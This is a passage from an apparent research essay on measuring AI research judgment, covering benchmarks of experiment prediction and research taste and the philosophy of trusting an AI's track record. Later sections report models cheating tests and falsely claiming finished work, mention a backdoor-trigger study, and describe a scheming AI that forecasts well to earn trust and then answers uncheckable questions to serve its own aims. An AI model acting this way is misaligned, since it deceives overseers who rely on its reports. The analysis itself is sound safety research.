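Correct predictions are better evidence of causal understanding when a change helps in one setting and hurts in another, because a rule about what usually works can then give the wrong answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe a variant of Muon, a method for adjusting a network's parameters during training. Similar changes had mostly helped in other set-ups, so a statistical method based on the most similar past experiments predicted a gain of 0.018. But this set-up already used Muon, and the variant made the result 0.036 worse. Claude Opus 5,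 without seeing any records, predicted it would be 0.035 worse.

Opus 5.5 gave a similar answer in one of the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. The competition was to predict which online requests for a free pizza would succeed, and the proposed change added a column for the giver's username, if known. A named giver strongly suggests that the request succeeded. Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96 standard deviations, and the actual improvement was 2.75. Kimi K3 predicted that the change would make the results worse. But Opus 5.5 was badly wrong in another experiment, where it predicted that increasing one penalty term tenfold would hurt a dog-breed classifier by 1.29 standard deviations. The change helped by 1.00.

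Researchers chose these examples to illustrate a point, so they show only that models sometimes reason about the particular case. A systematic test would apply the same change in many settings and check whether predictions change with the results. Park and colleagues did half of such a test by varying the number of answer options from 2 to 20 in 50 benchmark descriptions. GPT-5's predicted scores fell by 15.6 points on average, as one would expect, but nobody built the altered benchmarks to measure how far real scores would fall.

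### The missing failures

All the tests based on published papers share a further problem, because failed ideas rarely appear in them. Suppose researchers try 100 new methods and 20 beat the standard one. If they publish 16 of the successes and 8 of the failures, two thirds of the published methods are successes. A model that learned from those papers would give an untried method a 67% chance when the right figure is 20%. Its expected Brier score on untried methods would be

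0.2 × 0.8 + (0.67 − 0.2)² ≈ 0.38

which is much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. A test built from the same papers would not reveal this, because there the 67% is perfectly calibrated. The model might still rank new methods in the right order, so the bias does more harm to its probabilities than to its choices between two ideas.

Bansal and colleagues addressed the shortage by asking models for changes that would fail. These planned failures are probably easier to predict than failures that surprise whoever proposed the change. Their set also contains unexpected failures, since only 62% of the changes that GPT-6 Astra meant as improvements raised the score, and only 52% of Kimi K3's did. The overall results combine both kinds of failure.

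The unpublished ideas that Wen and colleagues tested are closer to ordinary research. People wrote half of them and an AI system wrote the other half, all as serious proposals. Researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one, whether or not it worked. Excluding ties, there were 33 comparisons between a new idea and the standard method. Wen and colleagues' system predicted 21 correctly (63.6%), compared with 77% on published pairs. With so few comparisons, its true accuracy on unpublished ideas could be as high as 77% or no better than chance.

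## Judging which research is worth doing

A group that could predict the result of every experiment would still have to decide which ones to run. The value of a research direction depends partly on what the same people would have achieved by doing something else, and they rarely get to try both. A test of this judgment therefore has no measured result to use as its answer key. Test designers instead look at what the field did next, ask experts, or let the model choose experiments and see how well they turn out.

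### What the field did next

Citations are the easiest part of a field's later behaviour to count. *TastyBench* used the speed at which papers gain them. Its developers took 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. They fitted a line to each paper's citations over its first 15 months:

citations after t months = a + bt

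The slope b is the paper's citation velocity. A model read short summaries of the papers' core ideas, two at a time, and chose between them. The developers then measured how closely the ranking implied by its choices matched the ranking by b. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, and longer summaries barely helped. GPT-5.1 did badly even though its training data run to September 2024, so it could have read the papers and some early reactions to them. But no people took the test, so the poor scores don't show that researchers would have done better.

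*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of outcomes. Models were given a frozen collection of papers, citation counts and publication histories, without internet access, and had to predict what the record would show by November 2025. In one type of question, the model predicts which of four papers from the same 2025 language-processing conference will have the most citations. In another, it predicts which of four levels of recognition a paper will receive, up to a best-paper award. Other questions concern researchers' shifting agendas, such as which field a professor will work in next or which professor wrote an anonymised new paper.

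Letting models search the collection as agents raised accuracy by about 60 percentage points on questions about professors, about 10 points on citations and little on awards. The questions about professors mostly required looking up someone's earlier papers, which takes diligence more than judgment. On awards for papers from after the cutoff, the models scored between 0% and 34%, while guessing among the four levels would give 25%. Some of the low scores probably reflect agents running out of turns, which happened in 29% of the runs that Ye and colleagues examined.

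They argue that only questions from after the cutoff rule out memorisation. Their award results show little sign of memorisation, though, because seven of the 11 models did better on the newer papers. Both conferences in the citation questions took place before GPT-5.2's training cutoff at the end of August 2025, so the papers may have been in that model's training data.

Citation counts also measure attention. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, cite earlier research showing that such measures reflect the visibility of authors and laboratories, the prestige of the venue and network effects more than the quality of the work. A model could do well on these measures by learning which topics were fashionable, without judging which topics deserved attention.

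### Matching the papers people wrote

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared research proposals written by AI agents with what people chose to work on. The agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025. The researchers compared these with papers that people published between January and August 2026. To compare reading, they measured how much the reference lists overlapped. To compare ideas, they used a language model to reduce each document to five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A second model checked which parts of each human paper also appeared in the most similar proposals.

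Rarer matches count more. If a share p of human papers match a similar human paper on some part, a match on that part has a weight of −log₂ p. In machine learning systems, one of the four areas, 43% of papers shared a motivation with a similar paper and 4% shared an approach, so a matching motivation has a weight of about 1.2 and a matching approach about 4.6.

Even human papers seldom match one another by this standard, so Zhong and colleagues express the agents' results as a share of the human level. The agents reached about 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas. They matched the field's problems and motivations much more often than its approaches. Enlarging the groups of proposals, in one area to 17 times their original size, still left a large gap. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because people writing in mid-2026 could respond to papers from early 2026 and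 the agents could not. The six models also did not include the strongest available.

When an AI proposal doesn't match a published paper, the mismatch is hard to interpret. For example, some large networks are divided into many parts called experts and run only a few at a time, and fetching the others from slower memory takes time. In one 2026 paper, researchers retrained the component that picks the experts so that it would reuse recent ones more often. An AI proposal for the same problem was to leave the network unchanged and predict which experts it would need next. The proposal gets no credit for this approach, although the comparison doesn't show that it would work less well.

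Zhong and colleagues asked 11 reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 of the human papers, without telling them which were which, to find out whether unmatched proposals were bad ideas or overlooked ones. On a 100-point scale, both matched and unmatched proposals trailed the papers by 11 points in overall rating. On expected success, unmatched proposals trailed by 26 points and matched ones by 15. The researchers conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker, not overlooked. That is probably true of most of them, but the reviewers identified 86% of the proposals as AI-written, so the ratings were not blind in practice. The human authors could also abandon ideas that failed before publishing.

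Comparing the models raises more doubt about this answer key. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few, but reviewers rated its proposals the highest of the six, at 46.9, compared with 49.5 for the human papers. The exact order means little because the review included only 16 proposals from each model, but a good measure of research judgment should not rank the worst-rated model first.

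A smaller study, posted online in August 2026, applied the same idea to single papers. Seven models received only the main finding of each of four AI safety papers and tried to fill in the rest. Each model could propose up to 64 follow-up experiments per paper, and an AI judge counted how many of the missing experiments it had recovered. Results varied more between papers than between models. Together the models recovered all eight missing findings of one paper, but only two of seven for another.

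In the harder paper, models were trained on harmless recipes mixed with poisonous fish recipes, and then misbehaved only when a prompt mentioned fish or the sea. Five of the paper's missing findings concerned inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model on bad behaviour with an instruction that asks for it, so that the model will not behave that way without the instruction. No model made that connection unprompted. GPT-5.5 suggested reversing the data, so that the fish recipes were harmless and the others poisonous. This was a sensible check, but it earned no credit because it was not among the paper's experiments.

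The study also led to a dispute about memorisation. It had excluded Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 from the combined result for one paper because both reported recognising it. A reader pointed out that Haiku 4.5 was released before the paper. One of the study's authors admitted to using the wrong cutoff dates and suggested that the two models had hallucinated recognising the paper. He or she then asked models to name each paper's authors from its title. No model could name any author of the disputed paper. For another paper, three models named four of the five authors, probably because most of those authors had written a well-known earlier paper on a related subject.

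The reader proposed a better check: asking a model for everything it remembers about a paper and comparing its answer with the guesses of a model too old to have seen the paper. Both sides thought memorisation had not affected the main results. The reader was more worried about the small number of papers.

### Why predicting a field is different from advising it

Trehan and Chopra gave eight models 80 choices between the next step recommended in a paper and a plausible alternative from a similar paper. Models consistently chose the recommended step, regardless of which option came first, in 45% to 68% of pairs, and consistently chose the alternative in 15% to 36%. On 24 pairs, at least four models consistently preferred the alternative. Trehan and Chopra report these disagreements as differences in preference rather than errors, since researchers may be wrong about what to do next. A higher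 score would not necessarily show better judgment, because always picking the option worded more like the project description would have scored 80%.

The same caution applies to whole fields. Researchers choose directions partly on merit and partly because of funding, equipment, fashion and what famous laboratories have just announced. Suppose a model had predicted in December 2025 that more interpretability teams would give up on complete understanding. Anthropic's change of priorities a year later would count in the model's favour, but it would not show that giving up was the right choice.

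A correct prediction may be poor advice. If twenty teams are about to try a method, a model that recommends it to one more team has correctly predicted what researchers will do, but its recommendation adds little. That team might learn more from trying something nobody else plans to do, though the published record contains no results for directions that everyone ignored.

### Agreement with experts

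Another option is to ask experienced researchers which proposals are better. For *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, when one researcher preferred a proposal, a researcher from the other pair shared that preference only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgments that the first researcher was very confident in. Averaging the discussion partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement, so the discussion itself seems to have increased agreement, although there were only a few dozen comparisons of each kind.

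Baig and colleagues used an AI to classify 129 disagreements from the transcripts. In 17%, somebody had misread the proposal, which a conversation can easily correct. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise or how future AIs would behave. In another 21%, they weighted importance, novelty and feasibility differently. A conversation may bring people closer on the last two kinds of disagreement, but it gives them no new evidence about who is right.

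The final test keeps only pairs on which one researcher had strong confidence and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. This makes the answer key cleaner but removes the close calls, where good judgment might matter most. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, and three supplied 79.

The human figure of 77% comes from comparing each label with the scores of other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who supplied the label, so it is not a score that anyone got by taking the test. A more common measure of agreement gives 83%, but Baig and colleagues could apply it to only 50 pairs. Without the four proposals that appear in ten pairs each, the human figure falls to about 70% and Claude Fable 5 scores 62%. The gap between people and the best model may therefore be smaller than in the headline results.

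The instructions also affected some models' scores. In the main version, Baig and colleagues told models to predict a particular researcher's taste, "not your own". When they asked for the model's own judgment instead, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5's stayed at 60%. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, which everyone was supposed to disregard under the rubric. Fable 5 picked the preferred proposal in 69% of pairs where the proposals answered different questions, but in only 31% of the 18 pairs where they answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the 31% to 47%.

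Models and researchers also seemed to value different things. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' judgments of importance correlated strongly with their own preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). Their judgments of novelty correlated better with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) and had little relation to the models' own. The models may misjudge importance, or the researchers may overvalue novelty, but the disagreement counts against the models in the test either way.

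A simple calculation shows how this limits the test. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that a rater picks it with probability r and a model with probability m, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = rm + (1 − r)(1 − m)

If two equally good raters agree 77% of the time, each is right about 87% of the time. A model with perfect judgment would then score 87% against a rater's answers, and a model that scored 60% would be right about 64% of the time. A score above 87% would mean that the model shared some of the raters' mistakes. A score of 82% could come from a model that judges better than the raters, or from a worse one that has learned to imitate them.

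Raters can also share mistakes. Suppose they all preferred the wrong proposal in a fifth of the pairs and the right one in the rest. They would agree with each other 100% of the time, but a perfect judge would agree with them only 80% of the time and would look less accurate than the raters. Adding more raters with the same training and outlook would not fix this.

Expert opinion is available at once, and most real decisions rely on it. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in a selection round for an AI safety fellowship without telling the selectors. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them.

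### Running the experiments a model chooses

A test can rely less on opinion if it runs the experiments a model proposes and measures their results. *TasteVal* sets eight machine-learning tasks, each with a numerical goal. The tasks are secret, but a similar example has been published. The goal in that example is to choose 500 million tokens (word fragments) from about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, so that a small language model learns as much as possible from them.

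The model under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the reports. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so a model gains no advantage from programming better. Each attempt has 40 hours of computing time on one H100 processor. Twenty-four experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best expert attempt is the baseline.

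The main score is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = (expert's computing time to reach a score) / (model's computing time to reach the same score)

Suppose the expert's attempt ends after 40 hours, and the model reaches the expert's final score after 20. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2, so the model's choice of experiments helped as much as doubling the computing time. If the model never catches up, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. If the expert reached that score in 10 hours and the model needed all 40, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25.

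A second measure scores only the final result, regardless of time, on a scale where a crude solution gets 0 and the best expert's gets 1.

| Who chose the experiments | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
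| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |

Only Opus 5.5's interval lies wholly above 1, so the others may be no better than the best expert. The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because it sets their average over six runs against the best of several human attempts, which is partly due to luck. Opus 5.5 cost about $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

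The lead looks smaller in the last column, where Opus 5.5 got only 14% further than the best expert. When progress slows towards the end of a run, even a slightly better researcher can reach a given score much sooner. The trend also depends on the measure. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final results have doubled every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration.

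The obvious objection is that this is metric optimisation. Somebody else has chosen the problem, defined success and supplied a fast, reliable way to measure it. In the sparse autoencoder case, those decisions were what went wrong. If a task had been built around the error that DeepMind's team was reducing, whoever reduced it fastest would have scored highest.

In four *TasteVal* tasks, the researchers hid the metric and the data used to check progress, so models had to invent their own measure of success. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts used for comparison had been able to see the metric. The researchers also had a model classify 540 final submissions by originality. Most tuned or combined known methods, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the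 tasks probably reward invention too little to show whether models can invent.

The objection limits what the multiplier measures, but the multiplier still has some value. Deciding which experiment to try next and what to conclude from the last one is a large part of research, and here those decisions are scored against a result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The transcripts also show a weakness that isn't visible in the score, which is that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check it. The people who made the strongest human attempts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Opus 5 roughly matched the best experts here, though it scored near chance when predicting researchers' views of safety proposals. That difference is relevant to how far skill at one kind of question carries over to another.

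### How agents judge their own proposals

In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), agents also chose the question. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments inspired by each paper, once working alone and once as a team of copies. For every experiment, the agent stated in advance what result would count as a pass and how likely a pass was. It also ranked each set of five by how much they were worth pursuing. Another AI then attempted all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last. Unlike most tests of research judgment, *rTaste* therefore shows what the rejected options would have produced.

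Based on three AI auditors' verdicts on the results and a separate check of the literature, 194 of the experiments were sound, valuable and new. AI reviewers judged that only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way few researchers would have thought of. On one paper, the four larger models all wrote down the same experiment first, whether they worked alone or in teams.

The agents were worse at choosing among their own ideas. In 38% of cases, an agent's first choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But taking the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well, with a difference of 3 percentage points (95% interval from −8 to 15). The agents' ranking may therefore have been no better than the order in which they came up with the ideas.

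The agent's forecasts were better than a base rate, with a Brier score of 0.192 compared with 0.240 (lower is better). However, a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five descriptions did about equally well. The agent had also searched the literature and read the code, but Kanke found no sign that this improved its forecasts.

The pass rate of an agent's experiments is not a good measure of its judgment, because the agent sets the threshold. In one case, four agents or teams tested the same hypothesis, and the reviewers read all four results as supporting it. Three required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol generally set stricter thresholds and passed about half as often as Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, but their experiments were more often original.

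Models made every quality judgment in this study. Two of the three auditors were also being tested, and all three knew the results when they judged an experiment's value. They tended to give higher ranks to experiments that had passed, so hindsight may have influenced the answer key. Running every experiment is also practical only when the experiments are very small. These were limited to 45 minutes on one processor, whereas settling the choice between two interpretability programmes this way would take years.

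### A neglected idea

Suppose an AI recommends an idea in 2026 that nearly everyone ignores, and by 2036 the idea is the basis of a standard method. Good research judgment should include being able to spot such ideas, since a group that found one early would gain a great deal.

An answer key based on the field's behaviour would mark the recommendation wrong for most of the ten years. *TastyBench* left out papers with fewer than 20 citations, so a paper proposing the idea would never have entered the test. *Proof of Time* counted citations within months of publication, which would have been too early to credit the idea. In *IdeaTaste*, the proposal would have had no human counterpart, and reviewers who shared the field's view would probably have given it a low chance of success. Expert labels would have the same fault, since the idea is neglected because experts do not rate it. If they dismissed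 it very confidently, the filter in *TASTE* would make their error more likely to enter the answer key.

An advantage of running the experiment is that the model would get full credit if the idea improved the score within 40 hours on one processor, no matter how many people thought the idea foolish. But an idea that takes ten years to succeed may need bigger computers, better data or some other discovery first. A small trial in 2026 might then fail even though the idea would eventually succeed.

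Rewarding a model for disagreeing with everyone would also be wrong, because most neglected ideas deserve to be neglected. Suppose that ten out of 1,000 neglected ideas will eventually prove important. One model recommends 50 ideas that include five of the ten, and another recommends 50 that include none. The first model has excellent judgment, since 50 ideas chosen at random would have only about a 40% chance of including even one of the ten. But in 2026 the two models have the same record, because none of the ideas they recommended has citations, expert support or successful trials.

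Scoring the recommendations again in 2036 would distinguish the two models, but too late for anyone choosing between them in 2026. Testing models trained only on old text partly avoids this delay, because examiners already know which neglected ideas of 2011 had succeeded by 2021, though such models are still weak. The test would have to include the many ideas that failed as well as the famous successes, or a model could score well by recommending every unusual idea.

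## The argument from a track record to trust

Suppose the head of the interpretability group finds an AI system with an excellent record. It has forecast world events as well as the best people, predicted the results of experiments, and chosen experiments better than specialists did. The group head would now like to follow its advice on which research programme to fund, although nobody will know in time whether the advice is right. Getting from the record to the advice takes an argument with five premises:

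1. The system did not know the answers when it made its predictions.
2. The record shows skill, rather than luck or the selection of a flattering result.
3. The system that the group head relies on is the one that examiners tested.
4. The system applies the same judgment when nobody will check its answer.
5. The skill carries over to the question at hand.

If all five are true, the system's answer deserves as much trust as its record supports. If the system is right three times in four on questions like this one, its answer deserves about 75% confidence.

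An examiner can establish premises 1 and 2 by studying the test, using leakage checks for premise 1 and sample sizes and baselines for premise 2. The other three premises link the test to a later use, so they could be false even if the test was perfect. If each premise has a 90% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If any premise is false, the advice could still be right, but the group head would have to judge it on some basis other than the record.

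### How a novice can recognise an expert

People used track records to decide whom to believe long before AI systems existed. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice, who cannot judge a subject directly, can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice could listen to their arguments, count how many other experts agree with each, look at their credentials, ask what each stands to gain, or examine their track records. The arguments are of limited help because a novice usually can't tell whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. An expert who answers every objection quickly may know more, but Goldman warns that skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are. This warning applies strongly to language models because they can write a fluent defence of almost any position.

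Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence, but a novice doesn't seem to know enough to check the expert's past answers. He responds that a novice may be unable to answer a question at one time but able to answer it later. In 2000, an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see the answer. If somebody repeatedly gets such questions right in advance, a novice can infer, without learning any astronomy, that this person has special knowledge and methods.

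Goldman adds that luck is an unlikely explanation for a correct answer when a question has very many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of tens of thousands. Someone guessing the day of a single event in the coming century has about one chance in 36,500 of being right, roughly the chance of calling 15 coin flips in a row. Tests that ask an AI to choose between two research ideas have only two possible answers per question, so they need hundreds of questions to provide as much evidence as a few correct eclipse predictions.

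### Experts whom nobody can check

Goldman's method works only if the novice eventually sees the answer. Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, doubts that moral questions allow this. She argued in 2008 that people have no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy" on who gets moral questions right, as Sherman (2014) explains in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*. Moral philosophers still disagree, even after long study. Some people may have excellent moral judgment, but on her view nobody can identify them, not even those people themselves.

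In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, McGrath contrasted moral expertise with other kinds. People can check a weather app by going outside, and a cobbler's work by wearing the shoes. But when Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, disagree about a moral question, a listener has to use moral judgment to decide which of them is right. One of the interviewers inferred that people with poor moral judgment will tend to pick advisers who share it, whereas people with no sense of direction can still find out who has a good one.

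McGrath considers this a difference of degree. Unrest in a society, for example, is some evidence that the society is unjust. People can also keep a partial record of each other's moral judgment. If two friends have often disagreed, and one has usually come to agree with the other after more thought and experience, that friend has some reason to expect to do so again. This method is riskier with an AI system, because a person who keeps coming to agree with the system may have learned only that it is persuasive.

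Sherman argues that people can sometimes find reasons to discount one side of a moral dispute. Abolitionists could see that many defenders of slavery had a financial interest in it, and McGrath conceded that this gave abolitionists good reason to think their own judgment was better. No independent check shows that financial interest distorts moral views, but it is known to distort views on subjects where people can see the errors. It seems reasonable to infer from those checkable cases that it distorts moral views too.

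In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls the hardest cases cognitive islands. These are fields where outsiders have no test of expertise whose results they can understand, and which have no link to another field with such a test. Particle physics is not an island, because nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen considers morality and aesthetics the fields most likely to be islands. Some other fields are "cognitive swamps", where outsiders can check the experts only with great difficulty. High-end finance before the mortgage crash may have been one.

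On an island, a person with mistaken views may pick advisers who share the mistakes, and their advice then strengthens those views. Nguyen argues that this can happen even if nobody is lazy or dishonest. It could also happen to developers if they trained a model on conceptual questions by rewarding the answers they found convincing.

### Where alignment research falls

Non-experts can check the answers to some questions in alignment research, just as they can check a predicted eclipse. For example, anyone who can read a graph can eventually see whether a training method stopped a model from cheating on a set of tasks. Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that people can check through experiments and formal methods. He hopes that a huge amount of this work could then help people automate conceptual research safely. In Nguyen's terms, this would link conceptual research to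 a field that outsiders can test.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are less hopeful in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They are concerned with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what an experiment on a weaker, safer model implies about a more capable one. Another is combining many uncertain findings into an overall estimate of whether the next system is safe.

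Human judgment has often been flawed in other sciences too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory made them give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research lacks a safe way to correct such errors, because an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake.

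Conceptual alignment research therefore looks more like a swamp than an island, because it has links to experiments and parts of it have become testable as models improved. Many of its claims also have consequences that anyone could recognise. For example, a safety case is wrong if the system goes on to cause a catastrophe. But unlike with the eclipse, people have to act on the prediction before they see the outcome, and a wrong prediction may do great harm. A few questions are partly moral, which raises McGrath's problem directly. Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that lobbies a government to reduce the risk of AI takeover and has to decide how much persuasion is acceptable.

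### Whether the tested system is the one in use

A human expert with a good record is often still available to give advice, but an AI model is less likely to be if its record covers questions that take years to resolve. The models that made ten-year forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024 will be long out of date when the answers arrive in 2034. In the research programme that Bowkis and colleagues describe, each generation of AI agents helps to assess the next, which then replaces it, so anyone who relies on the newest generation has a record only for earlier ones.

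Goldman allows that one person's record can support trust in someone else. If proven experts train other people, the trainees probably have comparable knowledge and methods, although some experts teach better than others. A new model may resemble a trainee, because developers often reuse much of the data and many of the methods behind the previous model. But they also make changes whose effects on judgment are hard to predict. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than Opus 5 on *TasteVal*, but newer models were not clearly better forecasters in the Metaculus comparison.

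Users could credit the track record to the developer's methods rather than to one model. Nguyen similarly trusts aeronautical engineering as a discipline because planes rarely crash, without being able to judge any engineer's work. Suppose five successive models have all shown good judgment. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for extrapolating from a run of successes, gives the sixth a 6/7 chance (about 86%) of showing it too. But the rule treats the models as interchangeable, and a new training method could break the pattern. Relying on a long chain of models, each assessing its successor, is riskier still. If each of ten models has a 95% chance of assessing its successor correctly, given that the earlier ones did, the chance that all ten do so is about 60%.

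The system can change even when the model stays the same. In *TASTE*, Opus 5 scored higher when the instructions asked for its own judgment. Premise 3 therefore covers the prompt, the search tools and anything else that affects the answer.

The work an AI is trusted to do may also differ from the test. Most forecasting tests collect separate answers to separate questions. Greenblatt imagines that full deference would involve thousands to hundreds of thousands of fast AI copies working in parallel, each able to do the equivalent of a decade or two of human work in a few months. In that time, the copies might drift from their original aims, or form echo chambers and become unable to change their minds. A record of separate answers would not reveal either problem.

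Greenblatt thinks the main difficulty is still how long people would need to review the results, not the length of the project. Developers could run a trial a fifth as long as the real project, and would then have to extrapolate only by a factor of five.

Using many copies may also add less evidence than it seems to. If 11 independent advisers are each right 75% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time. If 11 copies of a model always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 75% of the time. Goldman makes the general point with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once a novice knows that expert X believes a claim, agreement from expert Y adds support only if

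P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is false)

For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the agreement adds no evidence. Copies of a model share weights and training, which makes their mistakes more alike, though they are not necessarily blind followers of one another. In *rTaste*, even different models sometimes had the same idea first.

The same problem arises when AIs combine research findings. Suppose five findings each favour, by 3 to 1, the view that a system is safe. If they are independent, together they favour it by 243 to 1 (3⁵). If they all measure the same thing in the same flawed way, the true figure may be little more than 3 to 1. Bowkis and colleagues warn that an overall assessment could be catastrophically wrong in this way even if every individual finding is correct. An AI could have an excellent record on separate questions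 and still make this mistake.

### Judgment when nobody will check

Forecasting questions are easy to recognise because they usually include a date, a source that will determine the correct answer and an answer format. A model might therefore treat them differently from requests for advice, and its track record would then show only how it behaves on tests.

This could happen without any intention to deceive. Developers can reward accuracy when they train a model on forecasts, because the outcomes eventually become known. On conceptual questions, they may only be able to reward what human judges find convincing. A model could then learn to be accurate on the forecasts and persuasive on the conceptual questions. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

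They also cite evidence that models behave worse on harder tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These are no longer the newest models, and coding is very different from strategy. But a model asked a question whose answer can't be checked may similarly have no good answer and still be expected to give one.

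Training a model on forecasting also changes what its forecasting score shows. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt suggests never training the AI directly to make accurate forecasts, then giving it huge resources and asking it to forecast as well as it can. A system that was really trying might work out how to fine-tune a copy of itself for forecasting. It would account for differences between the copy's training data and the information available in the test, and weigh the copy's forecasts against other approaches. A good score would then be evidence that the system applies its abilities even to a task it was never rewarded for. If the system had instead been trained on thousands of similar questions, the same score might show only that it had learned a routine for answering them.

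Greenblatt calls this one of his more speculative hopes, and it conflicts with his aim of having developers make AIs very good at forecasting, perhaps superhumanly so. The obvious way to do that is to train them on forecasts. As a compromise, developers could train on forecasting and test on very different tasks, then do the reverse. Some of the best records so far would not meet his original condition. For example, Wen and colleagues trained their system on the same kind of question they tested it on.

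Developers who keep forecasts out of training can still fit a model to the test by trying many versions and keeping the one that forecasts best, though this usually fits the model less strongly than training does. Greenblatt suggests detecting this by using one set of tests to make improvements and a sufficiently different set to check whether the improvements still appear.

These precautions do not deal with an AI that deliberately behaves well on tests. Greenblatt sets scheming aside as a separate problem and assumes that developers have prevented the AI from behaving differently because it knows it is being tested. The argument from a track record needs both assumptions. A scheming AI with excellent judgment could forecast accurately for as long as this earned it trust, so its record would look just like an honest system's, however many ordinary forecasting questions it was asked. On an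 uncheckable question, it could then do worse than a coin flip by giving whichever wrong answer served its aims.

### Why a longer record may not help

Even an honest system might have skill that does not carry over, and a longer record may not reveal this. Suppose the group head considers two hypotheses about such a system. If it has general judgment, it gets 75% of uncheckable two-way questions right. If its skill is narrow, it gets 50% of them right, no better than a coin flip. Under both hypotheses it gets 80% of checkable questions right. If the hypotheses are equally likely at the start, its expected accuracy on an uncheckable question is

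0.5 × 75% + 0.5 × 50% = 62.5%

Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | general judgment) / P(evidence | narrow skill)

Suppose the system answers 1,000 checkable questions and gets 800 right. Both hypotheses give this result the same probability, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds do not change. Expected accuracy on uncheckable questions is still 62.5%, and it would be the same after a million checkable questions.

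The checkable record can still rule out the possibility that the system is bad at both kinds of question. Suppose a third hypothesis, equally likely at the start, is that the system gets only 50% right on both. Expected accuracy on uncheckable questions then starts at (75% + 50% + 50%)/3, or about 58%. A good record on checkable questions soon eliminates the third hypothesis and raises expected accuracy on uncheckable ones to 62.5%, but no further.

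To learn more, the group head needs questions on which general judgment and narrow skill predict different results. Some conceptual questions are eventually settled, though too late for the people who first had to act on them. Suppose researchers collect 40 two-way questions of this kind, all settled after the system's training cutoff, and it gets 28 right. Starting from even odds between general judgment and narrow skill, the new odds are

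(0.75²⁸ × 0.25¹²) / 0.5⁴⁰ ≈ 21

Odds of 21 to 1 mean a probability of about 95% that the system has general judgment, so its expected accuracy on uncheckable questions rises to

0.95 × 75% + 0.05 × 50% ≈ 74%

A few answers can change the result substantially, because each right answer that replaces a wrong one triples the odds. With 25 right instead of 28, the odds would be slightly against general judgment.

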